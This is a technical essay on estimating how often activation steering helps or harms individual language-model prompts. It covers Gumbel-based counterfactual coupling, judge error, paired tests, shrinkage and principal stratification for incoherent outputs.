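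It also takes almost no extra work. As Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, already works this way, so a researcher can run both models with the same random seed. But different prompts should have different seeds. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), all the questions in one pass through a multiple-choice test shared a seed, and Qwen2.5-7B's answers within a pass tended towards the same letters. The shares of A, B, C and D varied almost 12 times as much between passes as they did after the researchers shuffled the answers across passes.

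### Counterfactual versions of an existing text

Often a text already exists and nobody kept the noise that produced it. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, showed how to work backwards to noise that could have produced it, a procedure called hindsight sampling. At each position in the text, the computer does the following:

1. It draws a winning total for the token that actually appears, from the distribution that the largest total follows.
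2. It draws a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution cut off at the winning total, because those tokens lost.
3. It subtracts each token's logit from its total, and what remains is the noise.

The researchers then run the edited model with this noise, and draw fresh noise if the new text is longer than the original. The output is a counterfactual text, which the edited model could have written with the noise that produced the original. Many noise values are compatible with the same original, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactuals.

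Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to test whether supposedly narrow interventions change unrelated text. They had GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b continue the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens, then produced counterfactual continuations under several interventions. Two of these were steering interventions, one towards truthfulness and one that moved representations of male biographies towards those of female ones. Another was MEMIT, which edits a model's weights to change a single fact. They used it in separate edits to change the location of the Louvre to Rome and that of koalas to New Zealand.

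Ideally, the continuations would have stayed the same. The researchers measured how much they changed by normalised edit distance, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length. MEMIT was the most precise intervention, with distances of 10–15%. The steering vectors also changed the content of sentences unrelated to their purpose.

MEMIT changed more than the targeted fact, even in text about the edited subject. In one counterfactual, the Louvre moved from Paris to Rome, but its founding date also changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder changed too. Among the counterfactuals for 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris, 45.4% still placed it there.

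Edit distance measures how much a text changed, and a reworded sentence may be as good as the original. These results therefore show that steering has side effects on individual texts, but not how many texts it made worse. Counting those would require scoring each original and its counterfactual for success or failure.

### What coupling does to averages and to harm

Corvelo Benz and colleagues scored the outputs, but they compared different models instead of steered and unsteered copies of one model. Coupling doesn't change either model's success rate, so it doesn't change the difference between the two rates. But it makes that difference easier to estimate, because both models sample with the same random numbers and less of the observed difference is due to chance.

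For the prompt with success rates of 0.6 and 0.7, the difference between two scores has a variance of $0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45$ when the runs are independent. If shared noise removes all the avoidable harm, the difference is 1 in a tenth of the pairs and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 0.09. The same precision then requires one fifth as many pairs of runs.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to compare two Llama models of different sizes on college computer science. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models but was almost zero for very different ones, because their scores were nearly uncorrelated even with the same noise. A gently steered model is close to its original, so steering experiments should be among those that benefit most.

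Coupling changes how often one model beats the other on the same prompt. Corvelo Benz and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge pairs of answers to 500 questions from users of a chat platform. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it shared first place when the runs were independent, but the uncompressed model ranked first alone when they were coupled, partly because coupling produced more ties.

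When responses are scored right or wrong, a run is harmed if the unsteered model wins against the steered one. The harmed share therefore depends on the coupling just as a win rate does, even with unlimited data. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) likewise treats pairwise judging as measuring a different quantity, whose value can depend on the coupling.

### Counterfactual stability

Some ways of sharing randomness lead to strange results. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example in which an intervention changes the probabilities of four outcomes from 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Instead of adding Gumbel noise, a sampler could lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and pick the one containing a random point.

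Suppose the point picks outcome 2 before the intervention. If the outcomes lie on the line in numerical order, the same point picks outcome 3 afterwards. If outcomes 3 and 4 swap places, it picks outcome 4 instead. The swap does not change any probability, so we cannot distinguish the two samplers from their outputs. The switch to outcome 3 is also hard to accept, because the intervention made outcome 3 less likely and left the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

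Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition that forbids such switches and called it counterfactual stability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ without the intervention and $p'_i$ its probability with it. If outcome $i$ occurred without the intervention, then outcome $j$ may replace it only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i},$$

that is, only if the intervention multiplied the probability of $j$ by a larger factor. In the example, outcome 2 may stay or give way to outcome 4, but never to outcome 3. Oberst and Sontag proved that Gumbel-max sampling always satisfies the condition.

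They also proved that with only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, the assumption that an intervention never moves any unit's outcome in the wrong direction. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a simple example. A model assigns token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and samples A. If the probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3, a stable sampler with the same noise must choose A again.

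If A is the right answer, this is the prompt from the table of bounds. Under a stable coupling, no run that was right can become wrong, so the harmed share is 0, its lower bound, and steering helps 10% of the runs. When steering lowers the success rate instead, the harmed share is $p_0 - p_1$, which is again the lower bound. For one-token answers with two options, choosing a stable coupling therefore means assuming the least possible harm.

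### Does a coupling reveal a fact or impose a convention?

On one view, rerunning a model with the same random seed can establish a fact about a single response. A computer's random numbers come from a program that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If a company recorded the seed of a conversation in which its steered model gave dangerous advice, its engineers can rerun the conversation with that seed and the steering vector switched off. Provided the software samples with Gumbel noise and the hardware adds numbers in the same order, the output is what that system would have written without steering.

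Ravfogel and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the Gumbel coupling. If a system chooses among more than two tokens by adding independent noise from the same distribution to each token's score, that distribution must be Gumbel to reproduce the model's probabilities. They acknowledge that this way of choosing is an assumption with a long history in research on human decisions, and that other mechanisms exist, some of which are also counterfactually stable.

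The opposite answer is that a coupling is a convention, and Oberst and Sontag's two orderings are the best argument for it. If the company switched to another sampler that gave each text the same probability as the old one did, the steered and unsteered models would behave exactly as before. But different runs would count as harmed, and the harmed share could change too, so that share does not describe the vector alone.

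Gumbel noise also has consequences that not everyone would want. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) stresses that observing a token always raises its probability in the counterfactual text, so the method tends to repeat the original words. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which an observation that seems irrelevant to the choice between two unobserved outcomes makes one more likely and the other less likely. It also calculates upper and lower bounds on counterfactual probabilities alongside the single value from the Gumbel method.

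The two answers fit different questions. The rerun is evidence about what a particular system would have done in a recorded conversation, because the sampler is part of that system. To describe how much harm a vector does, we should report $p_0$, $p_1$ and the bounds for each prompt, and state which coupling any more exact figure assumes. The lower bound is the most useful part of such a report, because at least that much harm occurs under every possible coupling.

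### Why stability does not survive a long text

Counterfactual stability concerns one choice between fixed alternatives, but a written answer contains hundreds of choices, each of which depends on the words before it. The final answer may therefore not be stable even if every choice is.

Suppose a puzzle has two routes to a solution. On route A the right next number is 12, and the model writes 12 with probability 0.8 and 20 otherwise. On route B the right next number is 20, and the model writes 20 with probability 0.6 and 12 otherwise. Steering only raises the probability of taking route A, the more reliable route, from 0.5 to 0.9, so the success rate rises from 0.70 to 0.78.

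Now give both runs the same Gumbel noise. In 40% of the cases, steering switches the run from route B to route A. The probability of writing 12 then rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the noise for that choice can have one of three effects:

| Share of switched runs | Route B, unsteered | Route A, steered | Response type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 (wrong) | 12 (right) | Helped |
| 40% | 20 (right) | 12 (right) | Always succeeds |
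| 20% | 20 (right) | 20 (wrong) | Harmed |

Steering helps 16% of all runs and harms 8%, even though the lower bound on harm for this prompt is zero and each token choice satisfies counterfactual stability. The harm arises because the noise that favoured the token "20" helped on one route and hurt on the other.

Shared noise becomes less informative as the text gets longer. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem for sequences of actions in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*. As a counterfactual sequence moves away from the observed one, the observation may stop influencing it at all, and the result is then an ordinary sample from the changed system. Ravfogel and colleagues saw something similar in their texts, where small differences in wording quickly grew into large differences in meaning.

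Other couplings can keep the texts together for longer. *Maximal coupling* makes the two runs choose the same token as often as their probabilities allow. If $p_v$ and $q_v$ are the probabilities of token $v$ in the two runs, they agree with probability

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p_v - q_v|.$$

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends this coupling for agents whose contexts have diverged, after a first implementation that shared a single random number between the runs fell short of maximum agreement. But more agreement between tokens doesn't make the coupling more correct. It also wouldn't prevent the harm in the puzzle above, because Gumbel noise already achieves maximum agreement when there are only two options.

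When a long answer is sampled with shared noise, a run counted as harmed may have failed by chance after the steered and unsteered texts diverged. The count of harmed runs would then move away from the lower bound and towards the result for independent runs. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because each prompt has only one steered and one unsteered text, however much they differ.

### Prompts, runs and people

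Whether steering "harms 10%" of something depends on what the researcher counts.

| Unit | Meaning of harm | What a researcher can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Steering lowers the success rate | The rates with and without steering, from enough runs |
| Single run | A success would have been a failure | Bounds, or an exact figure for a chosen coupling |
| Person | The person does worse with the steered model | Bounds, from a randomised trial |

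A prompt whose success rate rises from 0.6 to 0.7 with steering benefits from it, even though up to 30% of its runs may be harmed. Success rates are usually what matters to a developer deciding whether to steer, because nobody knows the random draws of the next conversation. Single runs matter when someone wants to explain a failure that has already happened. Oberst and Sontag compare such questions to medical malpractice cases, in which the patient must show that the injury would not have occurred without the doctor's mistake.

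Greedy decoding can produce both the steered and the unsteered text, but this is not enough when the outcome is something that happens to a person. Someone who has read one text cannot then read the other for the first time. The fundamental problem of causal inference therefore applies again, because we can observe only one of that person's two potential outcomes.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for experiments of this kind. A social scientist might ask, for example, which features of a comment at a town meeting make it seem civil. The researchers find a candidate feature with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into more interpretable parts. They then steer a model to write versions of the comment in which the feature is stronger or weaker. A later experiment could randomly assign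 these versions to readers.

Feldman and colleagues call these steered versions "quasi-counterfactuals", because steering towards one feature tends to change others. If the more civil version is also longer, the reader may like it for its length. Adjusting for a full description of the text does not solve this, because the description also reveals which version it is, leaving nothing to compare. They therefore remove the information about the steered feature from the description before adjusting for the rest, which substantially reduced the errors in simulations. No human readers took part, so the results support the statistical method but not any claim about how people respond to steered text. The method also estimates average effects for types of text, which do not show how many readers respond badly.

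*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes randomised trials in which 3,534 people talked to Llama-3.1-70B, steered to be more or less eager for a personal relationship with the user. Of these, 2,028 talked to the model every weekday for four weeks, and the rest had a single conversation. Each participant talked to only one of five versions, with steering multipliers from −1 to 1.

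Over the month, participants using relationship-seeking versions rated the model 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than those using relationship-avoiding versions, and scored 6 points higher on distress at parting from it. Both engagement and attachment peaked at moderate steering. These differences between groups do not show how many people became more attached than they would have with another version, or whether some became less attached.

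Giving every participant both versions in turn would not fix this, because the first version could change how the person reacts to the second. Kirk and colleagues' data suggest that this would happen. The relationship-seeking versions' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, as users tired of them and came to like the colder ones more.

Kallus's bounds apply to such trials, including those that measure outcomes on a scale. But each person contributes only one outcome under one version, whereas a researcher can run a prompt a thousand times and learn its success rates almost exactly. Age, loneliness or past use of AI would have to replace the prompt as covariates, and they describe a person far less completely than a prompt describes a model's input.

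## Estimating the helped and harmed shares from finite data

A steering study tests a limited number of prompts, and an automatic judge often grades the answers, so some of the changes the study counts will be accidents of the sample or grading mistakes. False gains and false losses largely cancel out in the average effect, but each one adds to the count of helped or harmed prompts, so estimating the shares takes more care than estimating the average.

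### The standard error of a paired effect

Since each prompt's effect is +1, −1 or 0, its square is 1 for every prompt that changed, and the mean square is the helped share plus the harmed share. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance, and the standard error of the average effect over $n$ independent prompts is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{helped}} + p_{\text{harmed}} - \mathrm{ATE}^2}{n}}.$$

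Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give the same variance for a comparison between a language model and a compressed copy of it. For 1,000 prompts, the two invented vectors that raise accuracy from 50% to 55% have very different standard errors:

| Helped | Harmed | Standard error | 95% interval for the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 30% | 2.5 points | 0.0 to 10.0 |
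| 5% | 0% | 0.7 points | 3.6 to 6.4 |

A reader can also invert the formula to recover the share of prompts that changed, even if a paper reports only the average effect on a right-or-wrong outcome and its paired standard error. The changed share is $n\,\mathrm{SE}^2 + \mathrm{ATE}^2$, and the harmed share is $(\text{changed share} - \mathrm{ATE})/2$. For one compressed Llama model, Kübler and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with a standard error of 0.19, over 25,282 questions. These figures imply that 9.1% of the answers changed between right and wrong, and their own count was 9.03%.

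Treating the steered and unsteered runs as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 2.2 points for both vectors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation because two models usually do poorly on the same questions, which makes the difference between them less variable. In ablation tests in *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), removing one part of the steering method lowered its average score from 1.015 to 0.969. The paired comparison was significant at the 5% level, even though the two scores' confidence intervals overlap. For the vector that helps 35% and harms 30%, however, the paired error is larger than the unpaired one because steering tends to succeed where the unsteered model fails, so the unpaired formula would overstate the precision.

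A harmed share $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 1.4 percentage points if 30% of 1,000 prompts were harmed. If no prompt was harmed, the formula misleadingly gives a standard error of zero, but the 95% upper limit on the harmed share is roughly $3/n$, or 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. In Li and Li's experiment, the harmed share was 2.4% in Qwen2.5-7B (95% interval 1.4% to 4.0%) and 9.5% in Phi-3.5-mini (7.3% to 12.2%). If the decisions were independent, sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

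### McNemar's test

The usual significance test for paired right-or-wrong outcomes, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If the helped and harmed shares are equal, each changed prompt is as likely to be harmed as helped, like a coin toss. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes 8 answers and breaks 1. Nine coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven 3.9% of the time. With larger counts, $b$ harmed and $c$ helped, researchers can compute

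$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and reject equality at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84.

The test can reject equality even when steering harms many prompts. For Phi-3.5-mini, steering corrected 107 decisions and spoiled 52, which gives a statistic of 19 and strong evidence that it did more good than harm. A vector that helped 300 prompts and harmed 300 would give a statistic of zero.

Two of Kübler and colleagues' compressed models show how little the test depends on the number of changed outcomes. One changed 8.7% of the outcomes, but its gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the test detected no decline. The other changed 9.0%, with more losses than gains, and the test detected a decline with a p-value of about 0.00002.

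Kübler and colleagues defend this property by arguing that outcomes change even when nobody has altered the model, so there is no natural null hypothesis for the number of changes. This is a good reason to ignore that number when deciding whether a compressed model is worse overall. But someone who wants to know how many prompts steering harms needs the number, and should also measure how many changes would occur without steering.

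The advice to drop questions that rarely change is also unsuitable for estimating shares. Dropping them saves computing time without weakening McNemar's test, but it removes prompts from the denominator. On a large multiple-choice benchmark, this raised the share of outcomes that changed under heavy compression from 20.6% to 31.1%.

### How an imperfect judge creates harm

Suppose a judge grades 5% of answers wrongly, independently on each run. A prompt that succeeds with and without steering will look harmed if the judge grades the unsteered answer correctly and the steered one wrongly, which happens with probability $0.95 \times 0.05 = 4.75\%$. It is equally likely to look helped. Prompts that always fail produce false changes at the same rates, so a steering vector of zeros would appear to harm 4.75% of prompts.

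For the vector that helps 5% of prompts and harms none, the judge would report this:

| | Helped | Harmed | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0 points |
| Judged | 9.0% | 4.5% | 4.5 points |

The judge's mistakes make the average only slightly too small, but they nearly double the helped share and produce a harmed share when the true one is zero. These figures assume that the judge's mistakes on the two answers are independent. If the answers are identical, a consistent judge will make the same mistake on both, and no false change will appear. The problem is therefore greatest when steering rewords many answers without making them better or worse.

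A standard correction uses a sample of answers that people have also graded. Let $q_1$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of all answers, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the true success rate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Applying this correction to both runs restores the average effect of 5 points. To correct the harmed share, a researcher can replace $p$ with each single verdict (1 or 0) to get a corrected score $U_i$ for each run, then average $U_i(0)\,[1 - U_i(1)]$ over the prompts. In the example, this gives the correct harmed share of zero, apart from sampling error. This correction also requires the judge's mistakes on the two runs to be independent once we know which answers are right.

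The judge may also be less accurate on steered text, which can be repetitive or oddly worded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration for two models when the judge's quality differs between them. The human-graded sample should therefore include both steered and unsteered answers, with error rates estimated separately for each. Calibration can also show that a judge is unusable. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) required an average classification score (macro-F1) of 0.80 against three human raters, but their automatic judge reached 0.56.

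### Control runs

Three controls help to separate harm caused by the steering vector from other changes.

| Control | Changes that it reveals |
|---|---|
| Run the unsteered model again | Rounding, sampling and inconsistent grading |
| Add a random vector of equal length | All of these, plus disturbance that almost any vector would cause |
| Have a second judge grade the same answers | Grading mistakes that the two judges do not share |

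Kübler and colleagues ran the first control and found that repeating the same command at a temperature of zero switched 1.3% of outcomes between right and wrong, while changing the hardware or software switched up to 2.8%. A harmed share of 1% would be hard to distinguish from this background variation. If two judges each err independently 5% of the time, counting a prompt as harmed only when both mark it so would reduce the false harm from 4.75% to about 0.2%, but would also miss nearly a fifth of the truly harmed prompts. Two language models may well share mistakes, which would make the reduction in false harm smaller.

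Steering studies already commonly use random vectors. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five, and *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses ten. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees, so Luo and colleagues scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They measured this change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In Qwen3-14B, random directions matched this way still produced 26.5% of the average effect of a vector meant to reduce sycophancy.

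*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) found average effects near zero for similar random-vector controls in four other models. The designs may explain part of the disagreement, because Raj averaged over attempts to strengthen and to weaken each behaviour, so a disturbance that always moved the score in one direction would cancel out. Researchers estimating harm should count the answers that the random vectors spoil instead of averaging the vectors' effects.

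Luo and colleagues' steering vector raised the logit contrast by 4.2 on average over 128 prompts, but lowered it by at least 1.5 on seven of them. The lower tail of its effects was not detectably better than that of any of their three families of comparison vectors. They caution that they did not establish how sensitive the tail test was.

They also tested 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. In three of four combinations of model and scoring method, steering improved results when the user was wrong and worsened them when the user was right. A test set containing only mistaken users would have missed that harm.

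### Noisy estimates for single prompts

When a model samples its answers, a researcher can run each prompt several times with and without steering, then count it as helped if its observed success rate rises and harmed if it falls. If many prompts barely respond to steering, this method overstates both the helped and harmed shares. In the earlier example of a vector of zeros and a success rate of one half, ten runs each way will make 41% of prompts appear helped and 41% appear harmed, with the rest tied. With a hundred runs each way, the false effects are smaller, but the shares rise to 47% each because exact ties become rarer.

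Repetition helps when the effect is real. If steering raises a prompt's success rate from 0.6 to 0.7, the observed rate will fall in 24% of experiments with ten runs per condition, in about 6% with a hundred, and in about 0.1% with four hundred. Repetition also makes the estimate of the average effect more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, pairing results by question and averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

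When the answer is a single token, Miller recommends using its probability, which removes the sampling noise. The logit shifts that Braun and colleagues counted are also free of this noise. But Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model under study. For example, if steering lowers the success rate on a two-option question from 0.52 to 0.48, greedy decoding turns that 4-point drop into a drop from 100% to 0%.

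Shrinkage corrects for the noise that remains. It treats each estimated effect $\hat\beta_i$, with standard error $s_i$, as a true effect plus noise,

$$\hat\beta_i \sim N(\beta_i,\, s_i^2), \qquad \beta_i \sim g,$$

and estimates the distribution $g$ from all the prompts together. Suppose that true effects centre on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that ten runs each way give a standard error of 22 points. A prompt whose success rate appeared to fall by 20 points then has an expected true fall of only 1 point. The chance that its rate fell at all is 58%, and the chance that it fell by more than 5 points is about 20%. The remaining 42% is what *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019) calls the local false sign rate, the probability that the true effect does not have the observed sign. Averaging the probability of a fall greater than 5 points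 over all prompts gives a better estimate of the harmed share than counting signs.

The answer depends on what the researcher assumes about $g$. *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage and False Discovery Rate Estimation, Allowing For Unwanted Variation* (2017) describes a popular method by Matthew Stephens that assumes $g$ has a single peak at zero. This assumption would suit a vector that has little effect on most prompts. For the datasets in which Tan and colleagues found two clusters of responses, a mixture model with a separate component for each cluster would fit better.

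### Related prompts and settings chosen on the test data

Researchers often produce test prompts by filling in templates, and prompts from one template tend to respond alike. If 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates and every prompt in a template responds identically, the study has only 50 independent observations, and the standard error of 2.5 points becomes 11. The clustered standard error handles partial similarity too. It adds up the deviations within each template $c$ before squaring them:

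$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c}(D_i - \bar D)\Big)^2},$$

where $D_i$ is the effect on prompt $i$, or a 1 for each harmed prompt and 0 otherwise if the harmed share is of interest. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error. A researcher can also resample whole groups of prompts, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of one question.

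Choosing the layer and multiplier on the test prompts creates a bias that clustering does not correct. If 20 settings are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 2.5 points, the setting with the highest estimate will look about 4.7 points better than it is, on average. Estimates from shared prompts are correlated, which reduces the bias. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows in simulations that the bias is largest when samples are small, noise is high and the options nearly tie. For the same reason, choosing the setting with the fewest harmed prompts makes harm look rarer than it is.

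Raj avoided this by choosing settings on one set of data, fixing them, and testing them on another. The gains in the target behaviour were nearly the same on both sets, at 0.125 on the first and 0.124 on the second. The limits on side effects were met less reliably. Raj required that steering lower scores by no more than 1 percentage point on each of three tests of general ability, allowing for sampling error. Of 24 settings that met this limit on the first set, only 9 passed both the behaviour and ability checks on the second. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed.

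Much of the failure at 1 point may be noise, as Raj acknowledges. If steering changed 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, equally often for better and for worse, the standard error would be 0.6 points. The lower confidence limit would be about 1 point below zero, so a vector that does no net harm could easily fail.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Many researchers check their results as they come in and stop when the evidence looks convincing. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, and repeated checking makes a false conclusion more likely. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this problem for experiments that intervene inside neural networks. The method first requires a precise statement of the target,

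$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\big[Y(X,I)\big],$$

the expected value of a score $Y$ between 0 and 1, over a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and a stated distribution $\Pi$ of interventions. The choice of $\Pi$ can matter a great deal. One simplified version of an image classifier agreed with the original 98% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. For steering, $\Pi$ would specify the vector, layer and multiplier, or a range of them.

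Asiaee then computes a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance of all containing $\theta$. In the more efficient version, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money for each candidate value of $\theta$ and repeatedly bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The interval contains every candidate for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units.

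This version needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples than a simpler one that ignores how much the scores vary. It took 102 samples instead of 1,875 to certify that a group of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 restored at least 90% of a behaviour on average. Researchers can also test likely failures more often and reweight the results to estimate the same quantity, but this did not reduce the median number of samples in Asiaee's comparison.

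Asiaee applies the method to means and differences between means, and does not discuss helped or harmed shares. The method extends easily to these shares when both runs are available, because the harmed share is the mean of a score that is 1 for harmed prompts and 0 for the rest. The estimate would still include the judge's mistakes, and when outputs are sampled it would depend on the coupling. However, the score for the attention heads is unsuitable for measuring harm. Asiaee replaces negative values with 0, so an intervention that moves the output the wrong way scores the same as one that does nothing.

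### What a steering study should report

- The four counts of helped, harmed, always successful and never successful prompts, with intervals for the helped and harmed shares.
- The average effect with its paired standard error, clustered if prompts share a template.
- The population of prompts, the vector, layer and multiplier, and which data the researchers used to choose them.
- The decoding method, the number of runs per prompt, and any coupling or shrinkage model.
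- The judge's error rates on steered and unsteered answers, checked against human grades.
- The same four counts for an unsteered rerun and for random vectors.
- The stopping rule, if anyone looked at the results before the experiment ended.

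## Principal strata, and comparing outputs that stay coherent

A researcher can classify a prompt as helped or harmed only if a judge can grade the model's answers both with and without steering. A large steering multiplier can make the model repeat one phrase or write incomprehensible text, which is neither true nor false. A researcher testing whether a vector makes a model more truthful then has no steered outcome for some prompts.

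If a researcher grades only the coherent answers, steering can seem to improve truthfulness even when the same prompts got just as many truthful answers without it. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts coherently without steering, and 50 of the answers are truthful. Under strong steering, 60 answers are still coherent, and 42 of those are truthful. Truthfulness among coherent answers rises from 50% to 70%, but the unsteered model also answered 42 of those 60 prompts truthfully.

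| Prompts | Number | Truthful unsteered | Truthful steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent in both runs | 60 | 42 (70%) | 42 (70%) |
| Coherent only in the unsteered run | 40 | 8 (20%) | Undefined |
| **All coherent answers** | | **50 of 100 (50%)** | **42 of 60 (70%)** |

The average effect on the 60 prompts is zero, although steering may have corrected up to 18 answers and made the same number of true ones false. The percentage rose only because steering made 40 answers incoherent, and most of those had been false.

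This is collider bias, which *Effects Conditional on Post-Treatment Events Generated by Independent Mechanisms* (Piccininni and Stensrud, 2026) discusses for randomised trials. Coherence depends on steering and may also depend on how hard the question is, and hard questions get fewer truthful answers. If the researcher keeps only coherent answers, the steered group will contain fewer hard questions than the unsteered group. Randomisation does not prevent this, because the selection happens after the intervention.

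Piccininni and Stensrud also show when a comparison of survivors is valid. Their example is a trial of cosmetic surgery in which a few patients die from a reaction to the anaesthetic. If only a rare genetic mutation causes the reaction, and the mutation is unrelated to patients' general health, the deaths do not change the mix of patients who remain. Steering would satisfy this condition if it broke easy and hard prompts at the same rate. In the steering example, it broke 16% of the truthful answers and 64% of the false ones.

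### Strata formed from both runs

Frangakis and Rubin's solution was to group units by both potential values of the intermediate variable. Here, let $M$ be 1 if an answer is coherent and 0 if it is broken. *Principal Stratification* (2018), a set of lecture slides, gives their definitions, which in this notation are:

- The *basic principal stratification* with respect to $M$ divides the units into groups in which every unit has the same pair $(M(0), M(1))$.
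- A *principal stratification* is this division, or a coarser one that merges whole groups.
- A *principal effect* compares $Y(1)$ with $Y(0)$ within one stratum.

With a yes-or-no variable such as coherence, there are four basic strata.

| Stratum | $M(0)$ | $M(1)$ | Usual name in trials with deaths | Prompts in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always coherent | 1 | 1 | Always-survivors | 60 |
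| Broken | 1 | 0 | Harmed | 40 |
| Repaired | 0 | 1 | Protected | 0 |
| Never coherent | 0 | 0 | Never-survivors | 0 |

A single run shows only one of the two values. A prompt whose unsteered answer is coherent is either always coherent or broken, while a prompt whose steered answer is coherent is either always coherent or repaired. The coherent answers in the two runs therefore come from different mixtures of prompts, so comparing them does not give a causal effect.

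Turning steering on or off determines which of the two values the researcher observes, but it doesn't change the pair. A prompt therefore belongs to the same stratum with or without steering. Comparing steered and unsteered answers within a stratum is like comparing treated and untreated patients born in the same year, since the treatment can't change which group a patient belongs to. This is why every principal effect is a causal effect.

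A prompt's stratum, like its response type, depends on the vector and its strength. A prompt in the always-coherent stratum at a multiplier of 1 may be in the broken stratum at a multiplier of 3.

Response types are constructed the same way as strata, but from the outcome $Y$ instead of coherence $M$, so each type fixes the effect on the outcome. A stratum fixes only whether the output is coherent with and without steering, so the always-coherent prompts can include helped, harmed and unaffected ones. In this example, we use the strata to find the prompts whose truthfulness we can compare, and the response types to describe how steering changes it for each prompt.

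### The survivor average causal effect

Statisticians developed this analysis for patients who die before anyone can measure the outcome. In *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, Rubin (2006) describes meeting the problem in the early 1990s while consulting on a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The company wanted to compare patients' quality of life after two years, but many patients did not live that long. Quality of life is undefined for a patient who has died, so better record-keeping could not supply it.

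Rubin illustrates the problem with an invented population.

| Share of patients | Survival | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Live either way | 900 | 700 |
| 40% | Live only if treated | 600 | Undefined |
| 20% | Live only if untreated | Undefined | 800 |
| 20% | Die either way | Undefined | Undefined |

Only the patients who live either way have two values to compare. The average effect on them is the survivor average causal effect (SACE):

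$$\mathrm{SACE} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1)-Y(0)\;\big|\;M(0)=M(1)=1\big].$$

In Rubin's population it is +200, and the treatment also raises the survival rate from 40% to 60%. But treated survivors average 700 and untreated survivors average 750, so comparing survivors makes the treatment look harmful. The treated average is lower because two thirds of the treated survivors are patients whom the drug kept alive in poor health.

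In the steering example, the bias is in the opposite direction, because steering removed the prompts on which the model was doing badly. The SACE is zero, while the comparison of coherent answers shows a gain of 20 points. A researcher who reports the SACE should also report the size of each stratum, because "no effect on truthfulness" would be a poor description of a vector that makes 40% of answers unreadable.

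### Other ways to handle broken text

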